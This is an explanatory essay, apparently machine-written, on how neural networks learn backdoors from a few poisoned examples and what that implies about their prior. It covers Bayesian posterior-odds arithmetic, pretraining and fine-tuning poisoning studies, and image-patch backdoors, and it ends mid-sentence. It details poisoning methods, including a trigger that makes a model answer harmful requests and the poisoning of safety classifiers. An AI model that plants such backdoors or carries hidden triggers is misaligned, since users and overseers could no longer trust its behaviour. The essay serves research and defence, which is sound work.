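# Backdoors learned from a few poisoned examples, and what they show about the prior of neural networks

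## What a backdoor is and what a neural network's prior is

A backdoor is a behavior that a neural network shows only when a particular feature, the trigger, appears in its input. To create one, someone adds a small number of examples that pair the trigger with the behavior to the training data. After ordinary training, the network works normally until the trigger appears. Most research on backdoors treats them as a security problem, but they are also evidence about how networks learn, because "behave normally, except when X" seems an oddly specific rule to learn from a few examples. The strength of that evidence depends on the network's prior, which here means what the network was likely to compute before it saw any data.

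### A small example

Suppose a company trains a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its answers match the labels on the training examples. The company has 10,000 labelled reviews. Of these, 9,900 are clean data, with correct labels and ordinary text. The other 100 are negative reviews labelled "positive", and someone has inserted the meaningless string "zqv" into each. These are poisoned examples, training examples that pair a trigger (here "zqv") with a behavior the rest of the data does not show.

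After training, the company can measure clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test reviews that the network gets right. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoor behavior appears. If the company adds "zqv" to 200 new hostile reviews and the network calls 190 of them positive, the attack success rate is 95%.

A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and barely changes clean accuracy. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) explains why this combination is easy to achieve, using an exact analysis of a simple model. In the model, the clean data form two overlapping clouds of points, one per class, and the poisoner shifts a fraction π of one cloud in a fixed direction and flips the labels of those points. The loss of clean accuracy is of order π², so poisoning 1% of a class lowers clean accuracy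 by roughly one part in ten thousand, up to a constant.

The trigger rule is the condition that decides which inputs count as triggered. In the example, the poisoner intended the rule to be "contains zqv". But a network that learned "contains any string absent from the clean reviews" would fit all 10,000 examples just as well and have the same attack success rate.

### The prior over functions

Before training, engineers set a network's parameters at random, usually drawing each one from a bell curve centered on zero. The untrained network already computes some function of its input, generally a useless one. A second draw gives another function. Over endless draws each possible function $f$ turns up with some frequency, and these frequencies are the prior:

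$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{M}(\theta) = f]\, P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, $P_{\text{par}}$ for the distribution used to initialize them, and $\mathcal{M}$ for the map from a parameter setting to the function it computes. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when a setting computes $f$ and 0 otherwise. So $P(f)$, the function's prior volume, is the share of parameter space, weighted by $P_{\text{par}}$, that implements $f$.

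*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured the prior of a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven bits make 128 possible inputs and hence $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. In ten billion draws from the prior, some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not happen if all functions were equally likely. The paper estimates from a fitted curve that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The frequent functions were simple, meaning that their tables of 128 outputs compress well.

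Why simple functions should take up more room is easiest to see from the extremes. A function that ignores most of its inputs survives a great many changes to the weights, while a function with an irregular table pins many of them down. The formal version comes from algorithmic information theory, which bounds the probability by

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

where $\tilde{K}(f)$ approximates the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network's architecture and not on the function. As Valle Pérez and colleagues concede, the argument does not prove that a bias exists, only that any bias will run toward simplicity. It is also an upper bound. A short description permits a large prior volume without guaranteeing one.

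A bias toward simple functions has to be steep to matter, because the number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, varied the steepness by widening the bell curve from which they drew the weights. With a narrow curve, the drop in each function's probability nearly canceled the growth in the number of functions, so random networks of low and high complexity were about equally common. With a wide curve, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that they dominated the draws, and trained networks generalized worse on simple targets.

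### The Bayesian-sampling view

Discarding every function that gets a training example wrong and rescaling the prior over the rest gives the Bayesian posterior. One could sample from this posterior by repeatedly drawing random parameters and keeping only those that fit all the training data. Researchers call this method Guess and Check, and it is infeasible for large problems. Practical training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from one random draw of the parameters and moves them in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error on a few examples.

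The Bayesian-sampling view is the hypothesis that the two procedures arrive at roughly the same functions, though there is no obvious reason they should. If it is right, the probability that gradient descent finds a function is roughly proportional to the function's prior volume times its fit to the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues made an initial comparison on their seven-input network, using two variants of SGD, and found close agreement with some scatter. They called the result promising but the question open.

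The main evidence came two years later. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They defined the function a trained network had learned by the labels it gave to 100 test images. About $10^{30}$ labelings of those images are compatible with a perfect score on the training set. They trained the network a million times with SGD and drew a million samples from an approximation to the posterior. The same few tens of functions held 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples held 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the posterior. The two sets of probabilities were also strongly correlated for other architectures and datasets, including film reviews and photographs of clothing, though not always as closely.

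The explanation for this correspondence is heuristic. When the regions of parameter space that belong to different functions vary in size by many orders of magnitude, a search from a random starting point will usually end in one of the big ones, whatever the details of the search. The correspondence should therefore weaken when the sizes are less unequal, and it did when 20% of the training labels were randomized. The functions that both methods found still held 99.3% of the posterior probability, but only 24.3% of the probability under the optimizer. Most of the optimizer's runs ended in functions that are very unlikely under the posterior. Poisoned labels also contradict the clean ones, but unlike random labels they follow a rule, so it is hard to tell whether a backdoor is more like the experiment with randomized labels or the one without them.

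The experiment also doesn't show whether the agreement between SGD and the posterior extends to triggered inputs, because all 100 test images were ordinary digits. Two networks that classify those images identically count as one function, even if one of them has a backdoor.

The approximation to the posterior is another worry. It relies on Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks. The *Lecture notes* (2026) on Gaussian processes and feature learning explain that in this limit the network's internal representations do not depend on what it is learning. This may matter a good deal for backdoors. In Seddik and Seddik's model, as the poisoned fraction π shrinks, the trigger strength needed grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ in a network with frozen features, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ in a network that forms a feature for the trigger. If π is 10,000 times smaller, the trigger must be 100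 times stronger in the frozen network and 10 times stronger in the other. This is a reason to distrust this particular estimate of the posterior for triggers, but it does not by itself show a gap between SGD and the posterior, because finite networks can also learn features under true Bayesian sampling.

Few people now defend the strict form of the view, that training samples from the posterior. It holds exactly for Langevin dynamics, a version of gradient descent with added noise, if it runs long enough. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives this for a two-layer network. But Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, point out that this would take unrealistically long, and they think the strict view is probably false for ordinary training. They consider it more realistic to claim only that the chance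 of landing in a low-error region follows that region's prior volume, while the exact spot within it depends on the optimizer.

Comparisons of SGD with Guess and Check have had mixed results. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, fitted networks to 16 images of zeros and sevens. With the initialization from an earlier study by Chiang and colleagues that was favorable to the view, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and Guess and Check 82.8%. With a standard initialization, SGD rose to 96.3% and Guess and Check did not change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, estimated volumes with methods from molecular simulation and found that the well-fitting networks with the largest volume generally did better than those that SGD reached.

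In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) trace much of the conflict to the amount of data. In their networks, whose weights take only two values, gradient descent's lead over random sampling on handwritten digits fell from 30 percentage points with 30 training images to 17 with 300 and 13.5 with 600. The decline was not smooth in every network they tried, and 600 images is still very little data. Architecture also matters. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified class of networks that Guess and Check improves as networks get deeper but worsens as they get wider, eventually doing no better than chance.

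Language models are built on an architecture called the transformer. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a randomly drawn transformer always has some inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. The function FIRST, which outputs the first bit, has no such inputs. For such long inputs, its prior volume is therefore zero, and so is its posterior probability, whatever the data. Trained transformers nevertheless learn FIRST at practical input lengths. Perhaps practical lengths are too short for the theorem to apply, or perhaps gradient descent finds parameters that random sampling never would.

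Prior volume predicts much of what SGD finds, especially when the bias is strong and data are plentiful. It is a first approximation, and it is still largely untested for backdoors.

### The odds of a backdoor

If the approximation is good enough, a single line of arithmetic settles whether training should produce a backdoor. Let $B$ stand for networks with the backdoor, $N$ for otherwise equal networks without it, and $D$ for the training data. Networks now give probabilities to labels instead of bare verdicts, so a wrong answer counts against a network without eliminating it. Bayes' rule gives

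$$\log\frac{P(B \mid D)}{P(N \mid D)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{P(D \mid B)}{P(D \mid N)}}_{\text{likelihood gain}} \; - \; \underbrace{\log\frac{P(N)}{P(B)}}_{\text{prior cost}}$$

The log posterior odds of a backdoor equal the log-likelihood gained by including it minus the log prior odds against it. If the result is positive, a model with the backdoor is more probable than one without it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

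The log-probability of a dataset is a sum with one term per example. If networks with and without the backdoor fit the 9,900 clean reviews equally well, the terms for those reviews cancel, and the likelihood gain comes from the 100 poisoned reviews alone. Suppose a network without the backdoor gives the label "positive" a probability of 1% on each poisoned review, and a network with the backdoor gives it 99%. Each poisoned review then contributes ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, and all 100 contribute about 460 nats. The two kinds of network are then equally probable given the data if the prior volume of networks with the backdoor is smaller by a factor of about $10^{200}$.

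Adding ten million clean reviews would not change this sum. It depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, which fits the finding that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor during the pretraining of language models of very different sizes. However, the clean reviews cancel out only if the backdoor barely changes how well the model fits them. A backdoor that lowers the fit by a thousandth of a nat per clean example would lose 1,000 nats over a million of them, more than the poisoned reviews add.

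The prior penalty for a backdoor is much harder to estimate, and attempts to do so from the local volume around trained networks are recent. Description length gives a naive guess of 3 ln 26, or about 10 nats, for singling out three letters from an alphabet of 26. Three poisoned reviews would offset that. But a network has to build its detector for "zqv" out of weights, and the penalty for those weights may not be similar to the description length of the letters.

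The formula leaves out another alternative to the backdoor: a network could memorize the 100 poisoned reviews one by one. It would fit them as well as a backdoored network does, so their likelihoods would be equal and the prior alone would decide between them. A preference for simplicity favors the backdoor here, because one rule covers all 100 reviews, while memorization requires storing information about each review separately.

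All of this concerns networks that start from random parameters. Many backdoor experiments instead use fine-tuning, which takes a model that has already been through a long first round of training, called pretraining, and trains it further on a smaller dataset. The tendency to stay close to the pretrained model then acts as the prior. Under exact Bayesian inference, the posterior from pretraining would become the prior for fine-tuning. But fine-tuning starts from one trained network, not from a distribution over networks, and stops after a limited number of steps. How strongly it tends to stay close to the pretrained model therefore depends on the step size and the length of training, as well as on any volume in parameter space.

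The difficulty of learning a backdoor can differ widely between a pretrained network and a randomly initialized one. A pretrained language model already has features for letters and words, so attaching a behavior to a rare string may be far easier than building a detector from scratch. Pretraining can also make the behavior itself harder to learn. A backdoor that is easy to learn in fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about the prior at random initialization.

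### The puzzle and four readings of it

Specifying a network with a backdoor seems to require everything that specifies a normal network, plus the trigger X and what to do when X occurs. Each addition should shrink the prior volume, and by the bound above it should shrink exponentially. Yet networks learn backdoors from a few hundred examples or fewer.

One interpretation is that the prior only weakly opposes whatever behavior the training data reward. Narrow behaviors in general would then be easy to learn, and backdoors would just be an example that is easy to study. Any small part of the training data that rewarded strange behavior could be expected to produce it, even if nobody planted it on purpose. This interpretation has the widest consequences and needs the most support, because it generalizes from triggers to all other narrow behaviors.

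Backdoors may never have been improbable under the prior, though. The length of a rule's description in English is a poor guide to how simple the rule is for a network. The transformer result instead measures how often a small change to the input alters the output. A backdoor that fires on one rare string leaves the output the same for nearly all inputs and nearly all small changes to them, so by this measure a backdoored network is hardly more complex than a clean one. Backdoors would then be easy to learn because their triggers are simple, and a narrow behavior with a more intricate condition might still be hard to learn.

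The same results are compatible with a prior that strongly disfavors backdoors, if the likelihood gain is large enough to outweigh it. Poisoned examples all agree with each other, and a network without the backdoor predicts them badly, so learning the backdoor from a hundred short reviews gained 460 nats of log-likelihood. If this explanation is right, no backdoor should form when the poisoned examples are too few or contradict each other too often.

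Each of these explanations can be partly true, but they all assume that training at least roughly samples from the posterior, and it may not do so at all. Gradient descent changes the parameters to reduce the error, regardless of how much of parameter space a solution occupies. Poisoned examples produce large errors as long as the network gets them wrong, so the parameters may move toward a trigger detector because one is nearby, even if such detectors occupy very little of parameter space. In that case, the ease of learning a backdoor would measure how close a detector is to the starting point, and the strength of the prior would make little difference.

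## 250 poisoned documents in language-model pretraining

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the largest pretraining experiment on backdoors. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. Earlier studies assumed that a poisoner would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same as the amount of clean text grows. For their largest model, 250 documents were enough, while 0.1% would have been about 150,000.

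Several quite different accounts of learning predict that the number of poisoned documents needed is constant, so the size of the number matters more for the question of the prior. 250 may be large, since an ideal Bayesian learner might need only a handful of documents.

### The pretraining runs

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had identified as a good use of computing power, so the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, which gave eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in training. They ran every setup with three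 random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger string and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The intended behavior was to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behavior partly because they could measure it at any point during pretraining, whereas many other behaviors only become measurable after fine-tuning.

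To test for the backdoor, the researchers gave each model the openings of 300 texts it had not trained on, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to choosing each token from 50 equally likely candidates. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

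No model developed a backdoor with 100 poisoned documents in its training data, but models of every size did with 250, and their perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The training curves give a more precise estimate of how many poisoned documents are needed than the range of 100 to 250. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published plots of perplexity against the number of poisoned documents a model had seen so far. Gibberish appeared after about 100 to 125 documents in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, 100 to 200 in the 2-billion-parameter model, and 150 to 250 in the smallest. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have stopped only just short of the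 number needed. Perplexity also rises after nearly the same number of poisoned documents in the 250-document and 500-document runs, especially in the larger models, even though the models in the 500-document runs saw poisoned documents twice as often.

The comparison across sizes is confounded because the larger models also read more clean text. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so if clean text dilutes the poison, the two effects could cancel and keep the required number of poisoned documents constant by coincidence. The runs with half and double the data test this by varying the amount of clean text at a fixed model size. A 600-million-parameter model that read 24 billion tokens developed the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents as one that read 6 billion, so a fourfold change in clean text made little difference.

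### Switching to German

Gibberish is a crude behavior, since the model only has to stop predicting well. Souly and colleagues also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, published checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at intervals during training. Souly and colleagues resumed training from the halfway checkpoint of the 6.9-billion-parameter version. In each poisoned example, a German translation replaced the 300 tokens after the trigger.

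The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5% over a fixed stretch of training. The attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on, regardless of their share.

The model in these runs also learned a fairly narrow trigger rule. Near-trigger accuracy measures how often the model keeps writing English when the input contains a string similar but not identical to the trigger. It stayed high while the poisoned examples were mixed with clean ones, so the model had not simply learned to switch language after any odd phrase. This only rules out broader rules that cover the similar strings the team tried.

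Near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat when batches consisted entirely of poisoned examples, but returned almost to 100% during further training on clean text. A batch is the group of examples whose errors training averages before each change to the parameters. The clean text evidently made the model's trigger rule more precise, even though the amount of clean text had no visible effect on how many poisoned examples the model needed.

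Souly and colleagues used the fully poisoned batches to test whether earlier clean training makes a model harder to poison. They took Pythia checkpoints from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on the same poisoned batches at the same learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches, so the last checkpoint was no more resistant than the first, even though it had seen four times as much clean text.

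### Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's public interface, to switch into German. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

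The number of poisoned examples needed in these runs is only near-constant, because it rises slightly with dataset size. The team searched for simple formulas that fit the results. In the ones they found for fine-tuning, the number grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so a hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed for an 80% success rate by about 10% to 20%. They warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. For the Pythia runs, the best formula did not include dataset size.

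For every poisoned example, the Llama experiment also included one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. Such examples are called contrastive clean data because they match the poisoned examples in task and format but lack the trigger and the behavior. Their number rose with the number of poisoned examples, and only the number of unrelated, harmless instructions grew independently. The experiment therefore shows only that unrelated clean data hardly matter. Contrastive clean data may matter a good deal, since *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding them can strengthen a backdoor, although a minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary.

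Two fine-tuning studies from 2026 support the basic finding. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali et al., 2026) found that a small, constant number of poisoned examples was enough to backdoor safety classifiers, regardless of the size of the training set. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 runs with a tool-using model, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But the number needed was much higher. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number needed is therefore roughly constant within a given setup but can differ more than tenfold between setups.

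### Why the amount of clean data drops out

The posterior-odds formula predicts this constancy with very little help. Suppose the training data contain $k$ poisoned and $m$ clean documents. Let $g$ be the average likelihood gain per poisoned document, $c$ the average amount by which a backdoor worsens the fit to a clean document, and $C$ the prior cost of the backdoor, all in nats. Then

$$\log\frac{P(B \mid D)}{P(N \mid D)} = k\,g - m\,c - C$$

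The backdoor becomes the more probable option once $k$ exceeds

$$k^* = \frac{C + m\,c}{g}$$

If the backdoor does no harm on clean text, $c$ is zero. The clean documents then cancel out, as the clean film reviews did, and the threshold is $C/g$.

The value of $c$ is probably tiny, since the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text. Standard benchmarks are consistent with this: a Pythia model with the backdoor scored within one percentage point of the original on all eight that the team reported. But benchmarks are not sensitive enough to detect a very small loss per token.

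The nearly constant threshold gives a much tighter limit. Increasing the training data from 6 to 24 billion tokens changed the smallest model's threshold by no more than about 100 documents. If each poisoned document contributes 20 nats (an assumption that the next part of this section explains), the extra 18 billion tokens penalized the backdoor by at most 2,000 nats, or about a ten-millionth of a nat per token.

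Under the formula, constant thresholds across model sizes mean that $C/g$ hardly changes between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The counts are slightly lower for the larger models, so they give no sign that a backdoor takes up a smaller share of a larger parameter space, as one might have expected because there are more parameters to get right.

None of this is strong evidence that training works like Bayesian inference, because a purely mechanical account of gradient descent makes the same prediction. When the trigger is absent from a batch, the parts of the network that respond to it cause hardly any error, so training hardly changes them. What the network learned from one poisoned document therefore mostly remains until the next one arrives. Long stretches of clean training can weaken a backdoor, but this seems slow enough to leave the number of poisoned documents needed nearly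 unchanged. A theory based on the poisoned fraction needs an additional explanation for this near-constant count. Seddik and Seddik propose that feature learning keeps backdoors easy to implant as the fraction shrinks, and describe this as consistent with the near-constant count.

### How many documents an ideal learner would need

The fact that the count stays constant therefore gives little help in distinguishing the possible explanations. The size of the count might help more if we could estimate $g$ and $C$. Souly and colleagues report neither, so the calculation below uses assumed values for illustration.

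The likelihood gain per document is smaller than it would be if the model kept predicting sensible English throughout the random tokens. Such a model might have a loss of 17 nats per random token. With a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, the best possible prediction has a loss of ln 200,000, or about 12 nats. Poisoned documents contain 650 random tokens on average, so the difference would come to more than 3,000 nats per document, and a single document would outweigh almost any plausible penalty from the prior.

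The trigger rule lowers a model's loss only on the first few of the 650 random tokens. After those, a model without the rule can predict more gibberish from the context, and it does as well as a model with the rule. If the rule reduces the loss by 8 nats on the first random token, then by 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 on the next five, the total reduction is 20 nats per document. Anything from 5 to 50 nats seems possible, depending on how quickly the model without the rule starts to predict gibberish.

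We can estimate the rule's negative log prior probability by its description length. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes about 12 nats, so a three-token trigger takes about 37. Including the behavior and its connection to the trigger, the total might be 50 to 100 nats.

| Assumed gain per document | Gain from 100 documents | Gain from 250 documents | Documents needed if the prior cost is 50 to 100 nats |
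|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 500 nats | 1,250 nats | 10 to 20 |
| 20 nats | 2,000 nats | 5,000 nats | 3 to 5 |
| 50 nats | 5,000 nats | 12,500 nats | 1 to 2 |

On the middle assumption, an ideal Bayesian learner would adopt the backdoor after about 3 to 5 documents. That number is low but not absurd, since *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough in linear models and small two-layer networks.

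The real models needed at least 20 times as many documents. Perhaps the prior penalty on the backdoor is far larger than its description length suggests. If training sampled from the posterior, and each document still added 20 nats of evidence, failure at 100 documents and success at 250 would put the penalty between 2,000 and 5,000 nats. Alternatively, the evidence may have favored the backdoor almost from the start, and gradient descent took a long time to learn it.

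### When the same evidence gives different thresholds

We can tell these apart by changing the order of the examples, how they are grouped into batches, or the learning rate. The posterior depends on which examples are in the data, not on any of these three, so if changing one of them moves the threshold, the threshold depends on something besides the evidence and the prior. Souly and colleagues changed all three, and the threshold moved each time.

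In the Pythia runs, the model had to see more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. Souly and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for further work, that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Putting more poisoned examples into one batch adds evidence without adding steps. In the extreme case, all 1,024 examples in a batch were poisoned. A Bayesian learner that gained just 5 nats per example would have collected over 5,000 nats from the first such batch, but the models still took about four batches to reach a high attack success rate.

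Those runs also show that the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. Four steps were enough when every example in the batch was poisoned, whereas the models in the main experiment went through a hundred or more poisoned documents. Pretraining takes many thousands of steps, so 250 scattered documents mostly fall into separate batches, and each contributes only a small part of its batch's parameter update. The comparison is rough because the behaviors and models also differ, but the threshold seems more likely to reflect the total parameter change toward the backdoor, which depends on both the number of steps and the size of each.

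The effect of the learning rate supports the same conclusion. In the fine-tuning runs with GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate by a factor of 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate from 90 to 20, in datasets of the same size. A defender of the Bayesian-sampling view could fairly reply that in fine-tuning the learning rate is part of the prior. But if the prior depends on the learning rate, the number of poisoned examples needed in a fine-tuning experiment is weak evidence of how much of parameter space backdoored networks occupy.

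The strangest results concern the order of the training data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with 20 poisoned examples at the beginning, some of the backdoor survived the clean training that followed. The same 20 examples at the end produced no backdoor, but 100 or more at the end worked very well. Fewer poisoned examples were enough at the end when 1,000 clean examples came first instead of 10,000. The clean fine-tuning seems to have moved the model's parameters to a point from which the backdoor was harder to learn. The team calls this path dependence and has no good explanation for it. It is also hard to reconcile with the Pythia checkpoints, where earlier clean training made no difference. The reason may be that the Pythia models continued the same kind of training as before, while fine-tuning was a new task for Llama.

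The way backdoors appear also looks unlike Bayesian updating. At 20 nats per document, a single document could move the odds of a backdoor from a thousand to one against to a thousand to one in favor. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity took about another hundred documents to climb from its first rise to its peak. Part of that climb may be real learning about how to produce good gibberish, so the comparison isn't decisive. Pallakonda and colleagues found that near their threshold the outcome depended on the random seed. Four runs with the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples ended with almost identical training losses but attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Under posterior sampling, such mixed outcomes should occur only in a narrow range where the odds are close to even.

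For these reasons, failure at 100 documents does not show that the prior penalty exceeds 2,000 nats, since gradient descent may just have been slow. Success at 250 is more informative. On the Bayesian-sampling view, training should rarely arrive at a function that the posterior strongly disfavors, so the prior penalty should be no more than the likelihood gain, which is about 5,000 nats on the middle assumption. This bound is loose. It allows a penalty of 50 nats, but it also allows strong resistance, with the prior volume of networks with the backdoor smaller by a factor of up to $10^{2170}$. If gradient descent can reach backdoors that the posterior disfavors, the bound does not hold.

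### Larger models and more complex behaviors

Souly and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters and leave open whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant in larger ones. The trend in their results gives no reason to expect a sudden rise, but the evidence from larger models is mixed. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several kinds of backdoor in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found no clear pattern with size. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked well at 70 billion parameters. One that shifted the sentiment of the model's answers worked at 8 and 12 billion but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion.

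They also leave open whether more complex behaviors need more examples. A pretrained model can already produce gibberish or switch languages, so the poisoned examples mainly have to teach it when to do so. There is early evidence that 250 documents are not always enough. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complex behavior after further training and found that 250 documents had no effect and 2,500 had almost none, though only in single runs. The further training was clean, so these results don't separate how hard the behavior is to learn from how hard it is to keep.

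The more serious gap for the question of the prior is that the study never varied the trigger rule on its own. Each behavior had one fixed string as its trigger. If the number of documents needed depends on the trigger rule's prior probability, a trigger that takes more information to specify should need more documents, with the behavior and the gain per document held fixed. If it depends mainly on how quickly gradient descent can build a detector, the number should depend on which features the network already has. The pretraining runs cannot separate these possibilities, because neither the trigger rule's prior probability nor how far the network was from having a working detector is known for any of the 72 models.

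## Image patches and small models in which a backdoor's cost can be calculated

The prior cost of the backdoors in those language models is unknown, because nobody can measure what share of a 13-billion-parameter model's possible parameter settings produce one. For a linear classifier, it can be calculated in one line, and it ranges from a fraction of a nat for a strong trigger to several dozen nats for a faint one, so about ten poisoned examples can outweigh it. Models this small also show when the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share of the data.

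### Patches on digits, faces and photographs

Research on backdoors in neural networks began with image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, to read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, they trained a network to read the first digit as the second whenever that pixel was bright. The backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of the test images with the trigger, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The corner is dark in every clean image, so the clean data contain no information about how the network should treat a bright pixel there.

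Gu and colleagues also trained networks to classify every triggered digit as the next digit up, which makes the trigger's effect depend on the rest of the image. The average error on triggered images was only 0.56%, and some first-layer filters seemed to serve only to detect the trigger. In some runs the error fell only after the team changed the step size or batch size, so optimizer settings mattered even in these small networks.

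The team reported success when triggered images made up 10% of the training data, or thousands of images. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) needed far fewer in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, which tested face-recognition systems with about 600,000 training images. With five poisoned images, a network learned to accept variations of one particular picture as a chosen person. With about 50, less than 0.01% of the training set, it learned to do the same for any face that carried a certain pattern, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

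Networks also learn such patches early in training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tested nine kinds of trigger, using each to poison 10% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With all nine, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and with six, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. Li and colleagues conclude that learning the backdoor is much easier than learning to classify the photographs.

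This comparison favors the backdoor in two ways. First, thousands of poisoned images have the same mark and label, so they all push the parameters in a similar direction at every step. The loss on these images fell even faster when the team increased their proportion. Second, the triggers come from published attacks, and an attack whose trigger was hard for networks to learn would never have been published. The result is good evidence about gradient descent and the triggers people choose, but it does not show how probable a backdoored network was before training.

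Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) give a reason to doubt that such networks were ever improbable. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, they argue that nothing in the data separates a trigger from an ordinary feature. When they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, the classifier learned to label any picture containing a hat as a cat. They also showed that a classifier trained on unmodified data will label many pictures "tennis ball" if someone adds a small tennis ball to them. An image classifier consists largely of rules like "behave normally, except when X", so a backdoor's rule is not unusual.

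Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature's strength as how much a network's output on images with that feature changes for each such image added to the training set. They put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. On images with the square, the networks' confidence in the false label rose steadily with the number of such images in their half, while their output on clean images stayed flat. The researchers assume that a backdoor is the strongest of all features that appear in equally many images, and their checks supported this in seven of eight setups.

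In the exceptional setup, 5% of the images carried a trigger, so each random half of the data contained about 1,250 of them, and adding more no longer changed the output. When the team trained on 30% of the data instead, each additional image had an effect again. More poisoned examples therefore stop making a difference once the network has learned the rule. But strength in this sense depends on both the prior and everything else that affects learning, and separating them requires a model in which the prior is known exactly.

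### The prior cost in a linear classifier

The following calculation uses invented numbers. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the input "positive" if the total, called the score, is above zero. Suppose we draw every weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a clean positive input has a score of 1. The trigger adds α to a feature that is zero in all clean inputs, like the corner pixel in MNIST.

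If $w$ is the weight on that feature, the trigger changes the score from 1 to $1 + \alpha w$. The answer flips when $w$ is below $-1/\alpha$. Because clean inputs never use the feature, a correct answer on the clean input tells us nothing about $w$, and so

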